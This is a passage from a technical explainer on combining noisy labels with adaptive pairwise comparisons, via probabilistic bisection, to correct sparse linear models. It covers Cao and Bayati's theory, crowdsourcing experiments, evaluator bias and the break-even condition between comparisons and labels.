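When κ = 1, the logistic formula also implies that a comparison whose midpoint is very near the truth gives as much information about the true prediction as one label whose noise has a standard deviation of γ. Each of the manager's answers to such comparisons is then about as informative as a price label with a noise standard deviation of $3,000, and roughly 35 of them would locate the true figure to within $1,000 with 95% confidence.

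This calculation assumes the formula is right. The power-one test assumes only that the better candidate wins more than half the time, and it takes about 100 answers to settle one question at that distance. The cap in Cao and Bayati's guarantee is even more conservative, at least 5,100 answers per question with their constants.

### The gap between the two candidates

The analyst also has to choose the gap Δ between the candidates. A small gap makes the question hard for anyone but a perfect evaluator, who can tell any two candidates apart. For example, at a midpoint of $49,000, predictions of $48,500 and $49,500 miss the manager's true figure by $1,500 and $500, and the manager picks the closer one only 58% of the time.

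Widening the gap to $2,000 raises this to 66%, but widening it further has no effect. If people judge by absolute error, their choice depends on the difference between the two candidates' errors, which is the smaller of Δ and twice the midpoint's distance from the truth. When the midpoint is $49,000 and the truth is $1,000 away, predictions of $44,000 and $54,000 have errors that differ by $2,000, and so do predictions of $48,000 and $50,000. A wide gap therefore helps while the midpoint is far from the truth, but no gap can make the errors differ by much when the midpoint is close to it.

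A gap can also be too wide. A manager who sees predictions of $5,000 and $100,000 may find both absurd and pick almost at random. Cao and Bayati illustrate this with a utility that levels off as a candidate moves away from the truth:

u(t) = 1/2 − 1/(1 + exp(−|t|)),

where the true value is 0. Suppose the midpoint is 1 and γ is 0.1. Candidates 0.2 apart, at 0.9 and 1.1, give 60% right answers. Candidates 2 apart, at 0 and 2, give 98%. Candidates 10 apart, at −4 and 6, give only 54%, because both are so far off that the evaluator hardly distinguishes between them.

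The best gap therefore depends on where the truth is, which the analyst doesn't know. In Cao and Bayati's procedure, the gap also stays the same throughout a run. This is why a narrower starting interval can be worth the extra labels it requires.

### What the freedom to choose each question is worth

If the evaluator is perfect, the seven questions above can replace 99 questions fixed in advance. Otherwise, the gain depends on what the analyst is willing to assume.

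Suppose the analyst assumes only that the better candidate wins more often than not. If the questions are spread evenly over [−1, 1], a fraction ε of them have midpoints within ε of the truth. Locating the truth to within ε takes about ε^(−2κ) answers in that small region, so it takes about ε^(−2κ)/ε answers in total. Adaptive questions avoid the extra factor of 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 0.01.

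If the analyst trusts the logistic formula and fits the whole curve to all the answers at once, questions fixed in advance need about 1/ε² answers at κ = 1, the same order as adaptive ones. They are still less efficient, because most of them fall where the manager's accuracy barely depends on the exact location of the truth. With candidates $10,000 apart, spreading the midpoints evenly from $30,000 to $70,000 would take about seven times as many answers as placing them all near $50,000. Placing them near $50,000 is a useful saving, but the ratio doesn't grow as the analyst asks for more precision.

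In classification, the gain from adaptive sampling also depends on the problem. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak (2007) derive limits on how fast any method can reduce its classification error, for broad families of problems defined by how regular the class boundary is and how the noise behaves. They use these limits to identify when the gain can be significant. For comparisons along one direction, the boundary is a single point, and κ describes the noise near it.

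Probabilistic bisection is only one way to choose questions adaptively. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) contrasts it with stochastic approximation, which resembles Newton's method for solving equations. In the simplest version, by Robbins and Monro, the analyst moves the estimate a little in the direction each answer indicates, taking smaller steps as answers accumulate.

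Frazier and colleagues use stochastic approximation as their baseline. In the ordinary case, where the evaluator's edge shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance (κ = 1), its error after T answers is of order 1/√T. They prove that the median in probabilistic bisection, with power-one tests, falls slightly short of this rate. An average of all the midpoints, with more weight on those that took many repeats, comes arbitrarily close to it. Probabilistic bisection is therefore no faster than stochastic approximation in this case, and most of the benefit must come from adapting the questions to earlier answers, whichever method is used.

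Frazier and colleagues still see reasons to prefer bisection. Its density shows how uncertain the analyst should be at any point. Stochastic approximation also slows down when its step sizes are poorly chosen. When accuracy has a floor, bisection is much faster, because its error falls exponentially while that of stochastic approximation falls only as 1/T. Yu, Banerjee and Ritov (2025), in *The Root Finding Problem Revisited*, propose another hybrid that may do better still, a bisection based on sequential probability ratios. They show that it attains the best possible rate even when the response changes only slowly near the true value, where Robbins and Monro's method can slow down.

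None of these rates include the delay between adaptive questions. Each new midpoint can be asked about only after enough people have answered the previous question, although the repeats of one question can go out together. Cao and Bayati write that the ideal test would collect answers from freelancers one question at a time, but they used simulations instead because of the complexity and expense.

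### From coefficients to predictions on real examples

People can rarely judge coefficients directly. In an example from Cao and Bayati, a clinician comparing two models of heart-disease risk can say which predicted risk looks more plausible for a particular patient, but not whether the coefficient for blood pressure should be 0.3 or 0.4. Comparing the models' predictions for a patient who is average in everything except blood pressure would isolate that coefficient, but real data may contain no such patient.

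Changing one coefficient at a time doesn't work with other examples. In the shop example, the true effects are −0.5 for price and 1 for advertising. Suppose the fitted model puts the advertising effect at 1.6. Product A is one standard deviation above average in price and two in advertising, so it truly sells −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 units more than an average product. If the analyst holds advertising at 1.6 and adjusts only price, the model predicts A's sales correctly when the price coefficient is 1.5 − 3.2 = −1.7. A perfect evaluator would therefore lead the analyst to −1.7 instead of the true value of −0.5.

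Cao and Bayati's procedure for real examples, *Active Comparison Selection*, avoids this by searching for the prediction itself. The analyst chooses s examples, one for each direction on the list. For each example, the evaluator compares two predicted numbers at a time, and the analyst bisects until they know the true prediction closely enough. The analyst can then use the s predictions to solve for the s unknown coefficients.

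In the shop example, suppose product B is two standard deviations above average in price and one above average in advertising. Bisection gives 1.5 for A and 0 for B. If a is the price coefficient and b is the advertising coefficient, then a + 2b = 1.5 and 2a + b = 0, so a = −0.5 and b = 1.

Cao and Bayati do the solving step by step with the Gram–Schmidt process, which turns overlapping vectors into perpendicular ones:

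1. Product A has the features (1, 2), and this vector is the first direction. Its squared length is 5, so the model's coefficient along it is 1.5/5 = 0.3.
2. Product B has the features (2, 1). Subtracting the part that lies along A's direction, which is 0.8 × (1, 2), leaves (1.2, −0.6), with a squared length of 1.8. This is the new direction.
3. The coefficient already found for A's direction accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units of B's prediction, where 4 is the inner product of the two products' features. The true prediction for B is 0, so the new direction must account for −1.2 units, and its coefficient is −1.2/1.8, or about −0.67.
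4. Adding the two parts gives 0.3 × (1, 2) − 0.67 × (1.2, −0.6), which is (−0.5, 1).

### How the choice of examples affects the cost

Bisection leaves a small error in each prediction, and solving the equations can magnify it. If the analyst puts A's prediction at 1.6 and B's at −0.1, each off by 0.1, the coefficients are −0.6 and 1.1. Both signs are right, and the distance from the true model is 0.14.

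Errors of the same size do more damage when two products are nearly alike. For example, both might be one standard deviation above average in price, with one product 1 and the other 1.1 standard deviations above average in advertising. Their true predictions are 0.5 and 0.6. If the evaluators are as accurate as before, with errors of 0.1, the analyst might get 0.6 and 0.5 instead. The equations then give a price coefficient of +1.6 and an advertising coefficient of −1, so both now have the wrong sign.

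The smallest singular value of the table of features, σ_min, measures this weakness. It is the smallest change in the vector of predictions when the coefficients move a distance of 1. Cao and Bayati bound the error in the coefficients by √s times the largest prediction error, divided by σ_min. Products A and B have σ_min = 1, while the near-copies have about 0.05, so the analyst would have to locate the predictions for the near-copies about 20 times as precisely to get the same bound. At κ = 1, this takes about 420 times as many comparisons.

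The analyst can look for good examples using only their features, without asking the evaluators anything, but the records may not contain any. If the shop advertises each product roughly in proportion to its price, price and advertising rise and fall together, and any pair of products will separate their effects poorly. For the same reason, it will have been hard to separate the two effects using the labels. The analyst could instead describe imaginary products, provided the evaluators can judge them.

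The total for s directions follows from the cost of one. Each run has to reach a precision of about ε/√s, which takes on the order of (√s/ε)^(2κ), or s^κ/ε^(2κ), comparisons. There are s runs, so the total is of order

s^(1+κ) / ε^(2κ),

as long as σ_min stays near 1 or above. At κ = 1, searching five directions instead of 100 reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 400. At κ = 0, the factor is about 20. The harder comparisons become near the truth, the more the analyst gains from a short list.

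The bound also contains the factor σ_min^(−2κ), so choosing examples that make σ_min larger lowers the bound. For example, σ_min is √2 for two products when one is one standard deviation above average in both price and advertising, and the other is one standard deviation above average in price and one below in advertising. Prediction errors of 0.1 then move the coefficients by at most 0.1. For some larger numbers of directions, such as four or eight, similar balanced patterns of high and low features give σ_min = √s, which cancels the factor s^κ and leaves a total of order s/ε^(2κ). This saving assumes that people can judge a product that is unusual in eight respects as reliably as one that is unusual in only one. Cao and Bayati's theory gives every example the same evaluator noise γ, so it can't be used to test this assumption.

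### Bisection in many dimensions

Running a separate search for each example is a workaround. Frazier and colleagues leave open whether probabilistic bisection can work in more than one dimension, and Cao and Bayati still list an efficient version for many dimensions as an open problem.

Correcting the model along several directions is harder partly because the median has no obvious counterpart. In one dimension, a single point splits the probability in half, and the answer indicates one side or the other. In two or more dimensions, infinitely many cuts do this, each corresponding to a different example and pair of predictions. The analyst must choose one and then track a density that grows more complicated with every answer.

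With a perfect evaluator, a joint search can save little over separate searches. Suppose five coefficients each lie between −1 and 1, and the analyst wants the whole model within 0.1 of the truth. Five separate searches take 25 comparisons. No method can guarantee that precision with fewer than 20, because each answer can at best halve the remaining volume of possible models. With noisy evaluators, nobody knows how much a joint search could save. An answer about one product also provides information about the coefficients that the analyst estimated from another, but the step-by-step procedure doesn't use that information. Cao and Bayati also leave open which examples would make the search most efficient.

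## How reliable comparisons are next to direct labels

The two-stage method needs fewer human answers only if people compare more reliably than they label. Cao and Bayati have a plausible reason to expect this: choosing between two numbers is easier than coming up with one. Crowdsourcing experiments support the idea for some tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the headline results suggest.

### Turning labels into comparisons

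An analyst can turn any two labels into a comparison by checking which is larger. If people compared two items by privately scoring both, asking them only for the comparison would throw information away. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether comparisons derived from labels are as accurate as those people make directly. They set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to give every item a number or to judge which item in each pair should have the larger number. They then turned the first group's numbers into comparisons and counted how often each group got the order wrong. Product taglines and search results have no right answer, so the "error" for those tasks is how often workers disagreed with one another.

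*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the work, reports the same seven tasks with mostly smaller gaps:

| Task | Direct comparisons, 2014 | Converted labels, 2014 | Direct comparisons, 2015 | Converted labels, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
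| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

In the later figures, direct comparisons still do better in six of seven tasks, but most of the gaps are small. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyses six of the experiments, lists 184 to 630 responses per group. At that sample size, a gap of three or four points is only slightly larger than its standard error. The gaps for circles and piano notes are clearly larger.

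Workers got through a set of items faster by comparing them than by labeling them directly, but a single comparison took about as long as a single label. For the search results, workers took a median of 105 seconds to compare the set and 185 seconds to score it. The response counts imply that each worker made 10 comparisons or gave 20 scores, because each comparison covered two items. That is about 10 seconds per comparison and 9 per score. For the piano notes, both come to about 13 seconds.

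### How much better comparisons have to be

A comparison gives only a yes or a no, so it has to be more reliable than a label to be as useful. Shah and colleagues calculate how much more reliable in a simple model. An analyst estimates the values of d items from n answers, which are either labels spread evenly over the items or comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of items. Labels have noise σ. In a comparison, the person perceives the difference between two items plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation τ, and picks the item that seems larger.

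With labels, the expected squared error per item is dσ²/n. With comparisons, the best achievable worst-case error is dτ²/n times a factor that depends only on τ and on how widely the values are spread. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and not on the number of items or answers, provided there are enough answers.

Shah and colleagues can only bound the factor within a very wide range. If the values lie between −B and B, the factor is between 0.0008v and 5/v², where v = Φ(2B/τ)(1 − Φ(2B/τ)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For B = 1 and τ = 1, the bounds guarantee that comparisons are more reliable if σ is above about 100, and that labels are more reliable if σ is below about 0.004. Most real tasks will fall between these two values of σ, where the bounds don't determine which is more reliable.

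When the items are nearly equal in value, a direct calculation gives a more useful threshold. The factor is about π/4, so fewer comparisons than labels are needed if τ is less than about 1.13σ. If people privately scored both items and subtracted, τ would be √2σ, or about 1.41σ, and it would take about 57% more comparisons than labels. Comparisons are therefore worth asking for only if people perceive the difference more accurately than they would by subtracting two scores.

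Shah and colleagues also estimated the items' values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per group, for the three tasks where this was possible. After rescaling the values to run from −1 to 1, the mean squared error for city distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with labels. The corresponding errors were 0.444 and 0.508 for piano notes, and 0.358 and 0.350 for spelling mistakes. Five workers gave half as many comparisons as labels, so comparisons did better for the amount of data than these errors suggest. But the rescaling helped comparisons by supplying the top and bottom of the scale, whose position cannot be determined from comparisons between items. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

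Shah and colleagues' workers compared two items, such as two circles, while evaluators in Cao and Bayati's two-stage method compare two candidate answers for the same item, so they need some idea of the right answer. Someone who underestimates every area by a fifth will still pick the larger of two circles. But if a circle fills 50% of its box and the same person has to choose between 40% and 55%, they will perceive 40% and pick that, although 55% is closer.

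### Counting dots

Cao and Bayati tested comparisons of candidate answers in their own Mechanical Turk study. One group of workers saw a square and typed the number of dots in it. The other group saw a square with two numbers and picked the one they thought was closer to the number of dots. A square with 32 dots came with the options 55 and 35. A harder one had 36 dots and the options 45 and 25, which are off by 9 and 11. The study had 50 tasks and 500 answers in all.

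Cao and Bayati assumed that a worker picks the closer number with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−a·r^κ)),

where r is the distance from the true count to the midpoint of the two options, a measures how sharp the worker is, and κ is the accuracy-decay exponent. They fitted a and κ to the choices, and calculated the label noise σ from the typed numbers. To see how uncertain the results were, they repeated this on 500 bootstrap resamples, which are random redraws of the same data. The average estimates were κ = 0.328, a = 0.132 and σ ≈ 29.7. The variance of κ was 0.061, so its standard deviation was about 0.25. Two standard deviations either side of the average run from below 0 to about 0.8, which covers most of the range that matters for the cost of comparisons. Cutting that standard deviation to 0.05 would take about 12,000 answers.

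Cao and Bayati then simulated both methods with these values. With the same number of answers, the two-stage method's median error was about 16% of the error from labels alone at a precision of ε = 0.3%, and about 45% at ε = 4.3%. The error from labels shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, so Cao and Bayati conclude that labels alone would need roughly 5 to 40 times as many answers to match the two-stage method.

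The error ratios in this study come from answers that a computer drew from the fitted formula. No person answered an adaptive sequence of questions. The simulation can't establish Cao and Bayati's claim that the advantage is "not an artifact of the modeling assumptions", because its evaluators are built to answer independently and share no bias.

The fitted values show workers choosing more accurately than they estimated only when the midpoint between the two options is within about four dots of the true count. That advantage comes from the low value of κ, the parameter the study measured poorly. With the average values, a worker picks the closer number 57% of the time when the midpoint is 10 dots from the true count, and 60% of the time when it is 30 dots away. A worker who instead made an estimate with a normally distributed error (standard deviation 29.7 dots) and picked the option nearer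 to it would be right 63% and 84% of the time. These percentages are rough, because the average a and the average κ may not fit the data well together.

The value of σ may also overstate how unreliable labels are. At 29.7, it is almost as large as the counts in the examples. Among 250 typed answers, a single "500" for a square with 32 dots would give σ = 29.7 even if all the others were exactly right. An analyst using labels would discard such an answer or take the median. Any general tendency to guess too high or too low also counts towards σ in Cao and Bayati's formula, although more labels would not average it out.

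### Judgments of text and speech

The quality of a text usually has no true value, so researchers often measure how much annotators agree instead. In the later figures from Mechanical Turk, workers disagreed on 44% of comparisons between taglines, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If all the pairs were equally hard, about two thirds of workers would have preferred the same tagline in each pair. The converted scores disagreed slightly less often, so comparing taglines did not make people agree more about their quality. Comparing search results did increase agreement, but only by four percentage points.

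Much of the recent work comparing scores with comparisons uses language models as judges. These studies can isolate how the form of the question changes a judgment, though the judges' accuracy is a separate question. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations used to test chatbots. They then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering and asked again. The four judges, open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, switched their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately.

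The quality of MT-Bench answers has not been verified, so some of the rewriting may have improved them. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The judges only had to say which answer followed the instructions better, and they could declare a tie. They declared a tie in 2 to 7% of comparisons, but when they scored each answer separately, the two scores were equal in 85 to 93% of cases. They still tended to favour the wordier answer, although they were instructed in the prompt to ignore length.

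A scale from 1 to 7 is also coarse, and a judge that gives most answers the same score will miss real differences as well as irrelevant ones. In *MENLO* (2025), for example, language models graded how native-like responses sounded in 47 languages on a five-point scale. Showing a model both responses before it graded each one raised the accuracy of the preferences implied by its grades by up to 18%, compared with showing one response at a time. The model could compare the two responses and still give them the same grade.

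Two studies suggest that comparing magnifies small differences, whether or not they matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the scores that two small OpenAI models gave to pairs of responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average. When the models had to pick a winner, their choice changed on many questions when the researchers repeated the comparison. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that models judging speech favoured louder clips in comparisons, though this preference often barely showed when they scored clips separately. One judge, UniSRM, scored a clip almost the same after the researchers added a second of silence at each end, but in comparisons its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069. Other judges reacted differently to the silence or often declared ties.

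Cao and Bayati's comparisons avoid most of these distractions because predicted prices have no tone or length. The distractions would return if developers used the same method to correct a model that writes text. Suppose one direction makes answers more detailed and therefore longer, and evaluators always compare two versions a fixed distance apart along it. As the search approaches the best level of detail, the difference in quality between the two versions shrinks to zero but the difference in length remains, so even a slight preference for long answers decides the comparison.

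### When one person repeats a mistake

The repeated questions in Cao and Bayati's search help only if the answers are independent, and one person's answers to the same question usually aren't.

With the stopping boundary from the previous section and η = 0.5, five identical answers in a row settle a question. Suppose an analyst puts the same question five times to the manager who is right 66% of the time, and the manager repeats the first answer each time. The search treats the result as right at least 75% of the time, but it is still right only 66% of the time. On a question that the manager answers with 52% accuracy, the result is right only 52% of the time.

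Weaker dependence also reduces the value of extra answers. If every pair among m answers has correlation ρ, the answers are worth m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 100 answers are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of answers is worth more than ten. Colleagues who trained together or read the same sales report can easily be this correlated.

The simplest remedy is to ask each person each question only once, which works if there are enough people. In the earlier example, settling a question about a price $100 from the true one took about 19,000 answers, and no carmaker has that many managers. Crowdsourcing platforms have enough people, but those people lack the expertise.

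An analyst can also measure the dependence between an evaluator's answers by secretly repeating some questions later in the session, with the options in a different order. If an evaluator is right 66% of the time and errs independently, two answers to the same question will agree about 55% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time, the second answer adds little. The analyst can then estimate an offset for each evaluator from their answers to many different questions, and allow for it when combining the answers. But these offsets only show how evaluators differ from one another. If everyone overestimates by $2,000, the analyst will mistake the shared error for the truth.

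### When everyone makes the same mistake

A bias that all evaluators share shifts the result of the search no matter how many people answer. Labels from the same people could have the same bias. With σ = 29.7 and a shared bias of one dot, the random error of the average falls to the size of the bias after about 880 labels, and more labels help little after that. Comparisons help here only if people are less biased when they choose than when they estimate. High agreement between evaluators isn't evidence of this, because a shared bias makes people agree more.

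Biases that depend on how the analyst presents the options are the easiest to fix. Randomising which option comes first turns a preference for the first position into ordinary noise. If evaluators automatically pick the first option in one comparison out of five, their advantage over chance falls by a fifth, and the search needs about 56% more repeats to compensate. Tripathi and colleagues showed their judges every pair in both orders and combined the results. Swapping positions doesn't correct a preference for the higher figure, because that preference doesn't depend on position.

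A narrower gap between the candidates can reduce that kind of bias. In the earlier example, the managers' preference for the higher of two prices $10,000 apart made the search end $500 too high. If that preference shrinks in proportion to the gap, placing the candidates $2,000 apart would reduce the error to $100. An analyst could start with a wide gap and narrow it near the true price, where a wide gap no longer makes the choice easier. A narrower gap doesn't help if managers misjudge the true price.

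To find the true value when evaluators share a bias, the analyst needs cases with known answers. Suppose people see 40 dots as 32. Asking them to choose between numbers will lead the search to 32. The search will reach 40 if they are instead asked whether the picture has more dots than a second picture whose count the analyst knows, because they underestimate both pictures in the same way. This method combines Cao and Bayati's search with the kind of comparison that Shah and colleagues tested. It requires reference cases close to every value the search might test, and evaluators who misjudge the reference and the new case equally.

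The analyst can also use cases with known answers to measure the bias and then subtract it. Measuring the bias to within ε takes roughly as many comparisons as finding an unknown value to within ε, so this is worthwhile only if the same correction applies to many cases. The known cases may also be easier than the ones that need correcting. For example, a manager who prices last year's cars accurately may still be wrong about a new kind of car.

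The labels from stage one can also be used to check the comparisons when they come from sales records, which don't share the evaluators' misperceptions. If the comparisons move a coefficient far outside the range consistent with the labels, an analyst should suspect a shared bias or a missing feature. But this range is wide when labels are noisy, which is when the two-stage method is most attractive. In the price example, 400 labels gave a standard error of 1, which is too large to detect a bias that moved the coefficient from −0.5 to +0.5.

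## The break-even point between comparisons and labels

With labels alone, it takes on the order of σ² s log d/ε² labels to bring a sparse linear model within ε of the truth. The two-stage method uses some labels to find the s directions, then about s^(1+κ)/ε^(2κ) comparisons to correct the model along them. Cao and Bayati weigh the two requirements against each other to find how noisy labels must be for comparisons to be worth using.

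### The condition

Cao and Bayati leave out logarithms, and also the labels of stage one, whose number stays fixed as ε shrinks. Comparisons then need fewer answers when

σ² s / ε² > s^(1+κ) / ε^(2κ).

Dividing both sides by s^(1+κ) and multiplying by ε² gives

σ² / s^κ > ε^(2−2κ).

The left-hand side is the LNCA ratio. Put another way, the label noise σ has to exceed s^(κ/2) ε^(1−κ), which works out as follows:

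| Directions and precision | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 10, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 3.16 |
| s = 10, ε = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 3.16 |
| s = 50, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 7.07 |

At κ = 0, comparisons beat labels whenever the noise exceeds the target precision ε. This is nearly always true, since otherwise a single label would be about precise enough. At κ = 1, the noise threshold doesn't depend on ε, because a smaller ε increases the number of comparisons and the number of labels needed by the same factor. Making the target ten times more precise therefore lowers the threshold tenfold at κ = 0, about threefold at κ = 0.5, and not at all at κ = 1.

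### Sharper evaluators and unequal prices

The exponent κ describes only how fast evaluators' accuracy falls near the truth. An evaluator's edge at a distance r from the truth is about c·r^κ, so two groups with the same κ can still differ greatly in accuracy at any given distance if their constants c differ. The number of comparisons needed grows as 1/c². Cao and Bayati keep c in their theorem on the total cost but drop it from the condition.

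Without c, the condition depends on the units of measurement. Suppose κ = 1 and the shop from earlier sections has five relevant features and label noise of σ = 20 units. Then σ² = 400, which is far above 5, so comparisons look much cheaper. If the shop counts its sales in dozens, σ becomes 1.67 and σ² becomes 2.8, which is below 5, so labels look cheaper even though nothing about the shop or its evaluators has changed. Including c removes the contradiction, because an error of one dozen is twelve times as large as an error of one unit, and c grows by the same factor.

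When people judge predictions by absolute error, c in the logistic formula is 1/γ. The condition at κ = 1 then becomes σ > γ√s, which no longer depends on the units. For the shop, it holds only if the evaluators' γ is below 8.9 units. For the carmaker whose manager has γ = $3,000, with five relevant features, it holds only if the label noise is above $6,700.

Prices enter in a similar way. If a label costs p_L and a comparison costs p_C, comparisons are cheaper when

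σ² / s^κ > (p_C / p_L) · ε^(2−2κ) / c².

The minimum σ therefore grows in proportion to 1/c and to the square root of the price ratio. With s = 10, ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, halving c from 1 to 0.5 doubles the threshold from 0.56 to 1.12. If comparisons also cost four times as much as labels, the threshold doubles again, to 2.25. Tripling an evaluator's edge justifies paying up to nine times the price.

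The price ratio depends on how the work is organised. Shah and colleagues paid their Mechanical Turk workers 20 cents per task in either format. For the search results, that bought ten comparisons or twenty scores, so a comparison cost twice as much as a score and the threshold for σ was 41% higher than at equal prices. Cao and Bayati note that when comparisons are cheap, for example because a language model makes them, the two-stage method is worth using over a wide range of σ and κ, so the exact ratio isn't needed. When a comparison costs a hundredth as much as a label, the threshold falls to a tenth of its equal-price value, but only if the cheaper evaluator is as precise as the expensive one.

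Cao and Bayati's dot-counting study shows how much c can matter. The study puts the fitted values into the LNCA ratio and concludes that the task lies well inside the region where comparisons are more efficient. For a single unknown count and a precision of one dot, the condition without c requires only σ > 1, and the estimated σ was 29.7. But the average estimates also give c ≈ 0.066, which raises the threshold to about 15. Reaching that precision would take roughly 880 labels or 230 comparisons, before any logarithmic factors. For a precision of a tenth of a dot, the figures would be 88,000 and 1,000, which is a far larger advantage for comparisons, but counting dots doesn't require that precision.

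### Which examples the evaluators see

The factor s^κ comes from the choice of examples rather than from having many directions. A comparison on an example that isolates one coefficient gives information only about that coefficient, whereas an ordinary label depends on all the relevant coefficients at once and so gives some information about each.

In Cao and Bayati's bound for real examples, the threshold for the label noise σ is proportional to 1/σ_min^κ, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the table of features. With eight directions, κ = 1 and c = 1, examples that each isolate one coefficient give σ_min = 1, and the label noise must exceed √8, or about 2.8. Eight products with balanced patterns of high and low features give σ_min = √8, which lowers the threshold to 1. Eight products picked at random, with normally distributed features, typically give a σ_min of only about 0.2,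 which raises the threshold to about 15.

The design of the questions matters just as much when people compare items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* derives how the error in estimating d items' values depends on which pairs people compare. Spreading n comparisons evenly over all pairs gives a squared error of order d²/n, and so does comparing every item with one reference item. If people compare only neighbours in a chain, the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n, because small errors accumulate along the chain. Asking people to pick the best of several items instead of the better of two changes the constants but not these rates.

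### Where the saving comes from

The shop's figures can separate the possible sources of the saving. Suppose it has 100 features, of which five matter, and wants the model within ε = 0.1 of the truth. Its evaluators have an edge of 5% when the midpoint of the two candidates is one unit from the truth, so c = 0.05 and they are right 52.5% of the time. These are the leading terms of each cost, without constants, stage-one labels or the logarithms of the search:

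| Method | Formula | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all features | σ²d/ε² | 4,000,000 |
| Lasso | σ² s log d/ε² | 920,000 |
| Regression on the five relevant features | σ² s/ε² | 200,000 |
| Comparisons, κ = 1 | s²/(c²ε²) | 1,000,000 |
| Comparisons, κ = 0.5 | s^1.5/(c²ε) | 45,000 |
| Comparisons, κ = 0 | s/c² | 2,000 |

Knowing the five features reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of d/s = 20 compared with ordinary regression, but only by a factor of log d = 4.6 compared with the lasso, and neither reduction requires comparisons. Cao and Bayati argue that when a new task depends on the same features as an old one, their method can go straight to comparisons, while the lasso must learn the coefficients again. But an analyst who knows the features can run an ordinary regression on them instead of the lasso, using labels for the new task.

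Choosing each label based on earlier ones doesn't help much either. Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, study an analyst who takes noisy measurements of linear combinations of a sparse vector's coefficients, choosing each combination after seeing the previous results. They prove that the advantage over measurements fixed in advance is in general minimal, however clever the strategy, though many people had expected it to be large. Adaptive questions are valuable in bisection because a yes-or-no answer is most informative near the truth, and the analyst doesn't know in advance where that is. A numerical label with constant noise is no more informative near the truth than elsewhere.

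The comparison format itself also doesn't help an evaluator who knows no more than the label. Suppose each evaluator has one normally distributed estimate of the true value and can report only one bit about it, such as whether it is above a threshold. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) shows that, with enough answers, the mean squared error is at least π/2 times what the full estimates would give, even if each question depends on all earlier answers. Matching the accuracy of the full estimates therefore requires at least 57% more answers. A good adaptive scheme attains this limit, so only the constant gets worse, not the rate in ε.

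*Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) extends the result to other kinds of noise, where the limit equals the variance of the sample median. If the estimates include occasional wild guesses, their median can be more accurate than their average, and one-bit answers can then be more accurate than an average of full labels. The analyst could get the same benefit by taking the median of the labels.

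The better rate therefore requires κ below 1. In the table, evaluators with identical accuracy at a distance of one unit need 1,000,000 comparisons at κ = 1 but 45,000 at κ = 0.5, because at κ = 0.5 their accuracy falls much less as the distance shrinks. Cao and Bayati's leading model of the evaluator, absolute prediction error, gives κ = 1. Under that model, labels and comparisons have the same rate in ε, and the bare condition reduces to σ² > s. Comparisons can still be the better choice, but only if people judge predictions with less noise than the labels contain, and their advantage doesn't grow at higher precision.

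### Upper bounds on both sides

Cao and Bayati compare a number of answers that is enough for their method with a number of labels that is enough for the lasso. To prove that their method needs less data, one has to compare its number of answers with the fewest labels that any method could use.

The lasso's error rate from labels is close to a proven minimum. *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls* (2009) shows that, under suitable conditions on the features, no method can have a worst-case squared error below the order of s log d/n from n labels. But that worst case includes coefficients too small to detect. Cao and Bayati exclude these by assuming that every relevant coefficient is at least β in size, so an analyst can select the features first and then run a regression on them that needs only σ² s/ε² labels. The log d in their baseline therefore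 overstates how many labels a sensible label-only method needs at high precision. Their condition is unaffected because it leaves out logarithms.

The formula may overstate the number of comparisons needed. Balanced examples can remove the factor s^κ, and nobody has ruled out a joint search over all directions that needs fewer answers than separate searches. So a failure of the condition doesn't prove that labels are more efficient.

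*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) proves lower bounds for a related problem, minimising a function using either noisy measurements of its value or comparisons that are probably right. For strongly convex functions of n variables, the expected error after T queries shrinks no faster than √(n/T) with either kind of query. The paper's algorithm achieves this dependence on T with both, but its error can exceed the lower bound by a factor of n. Comparisons therefore don't make the error shrink faster with T than noisy measurements do. The best dependence on the number of dimensions remains an open question, as it does for correcting a model along several directions.

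### The labels that stage one uses up

The condition leaves out the labels needed to find the directions, which is reasonable only when ε is small. As the section on feature selection showed, the shop's 3,700 stage-one labels already bring a regression within about 0.74 of the truth. Comparisons can save answers only below that distance, or in general only if

ε < β √(s / (8 log d)).

This limit does not depend on the label noise, because noisier labels raise the number of labels needed to find the features and the number needed to estimate their coefficients by the same factor. No amount of noise therefore makes stage one negligible. With the larger constants in Cao and Bayati's guarantee, stage one takes about 233,000 labels and the limit on ε falls from 0.74 to about 0.09.

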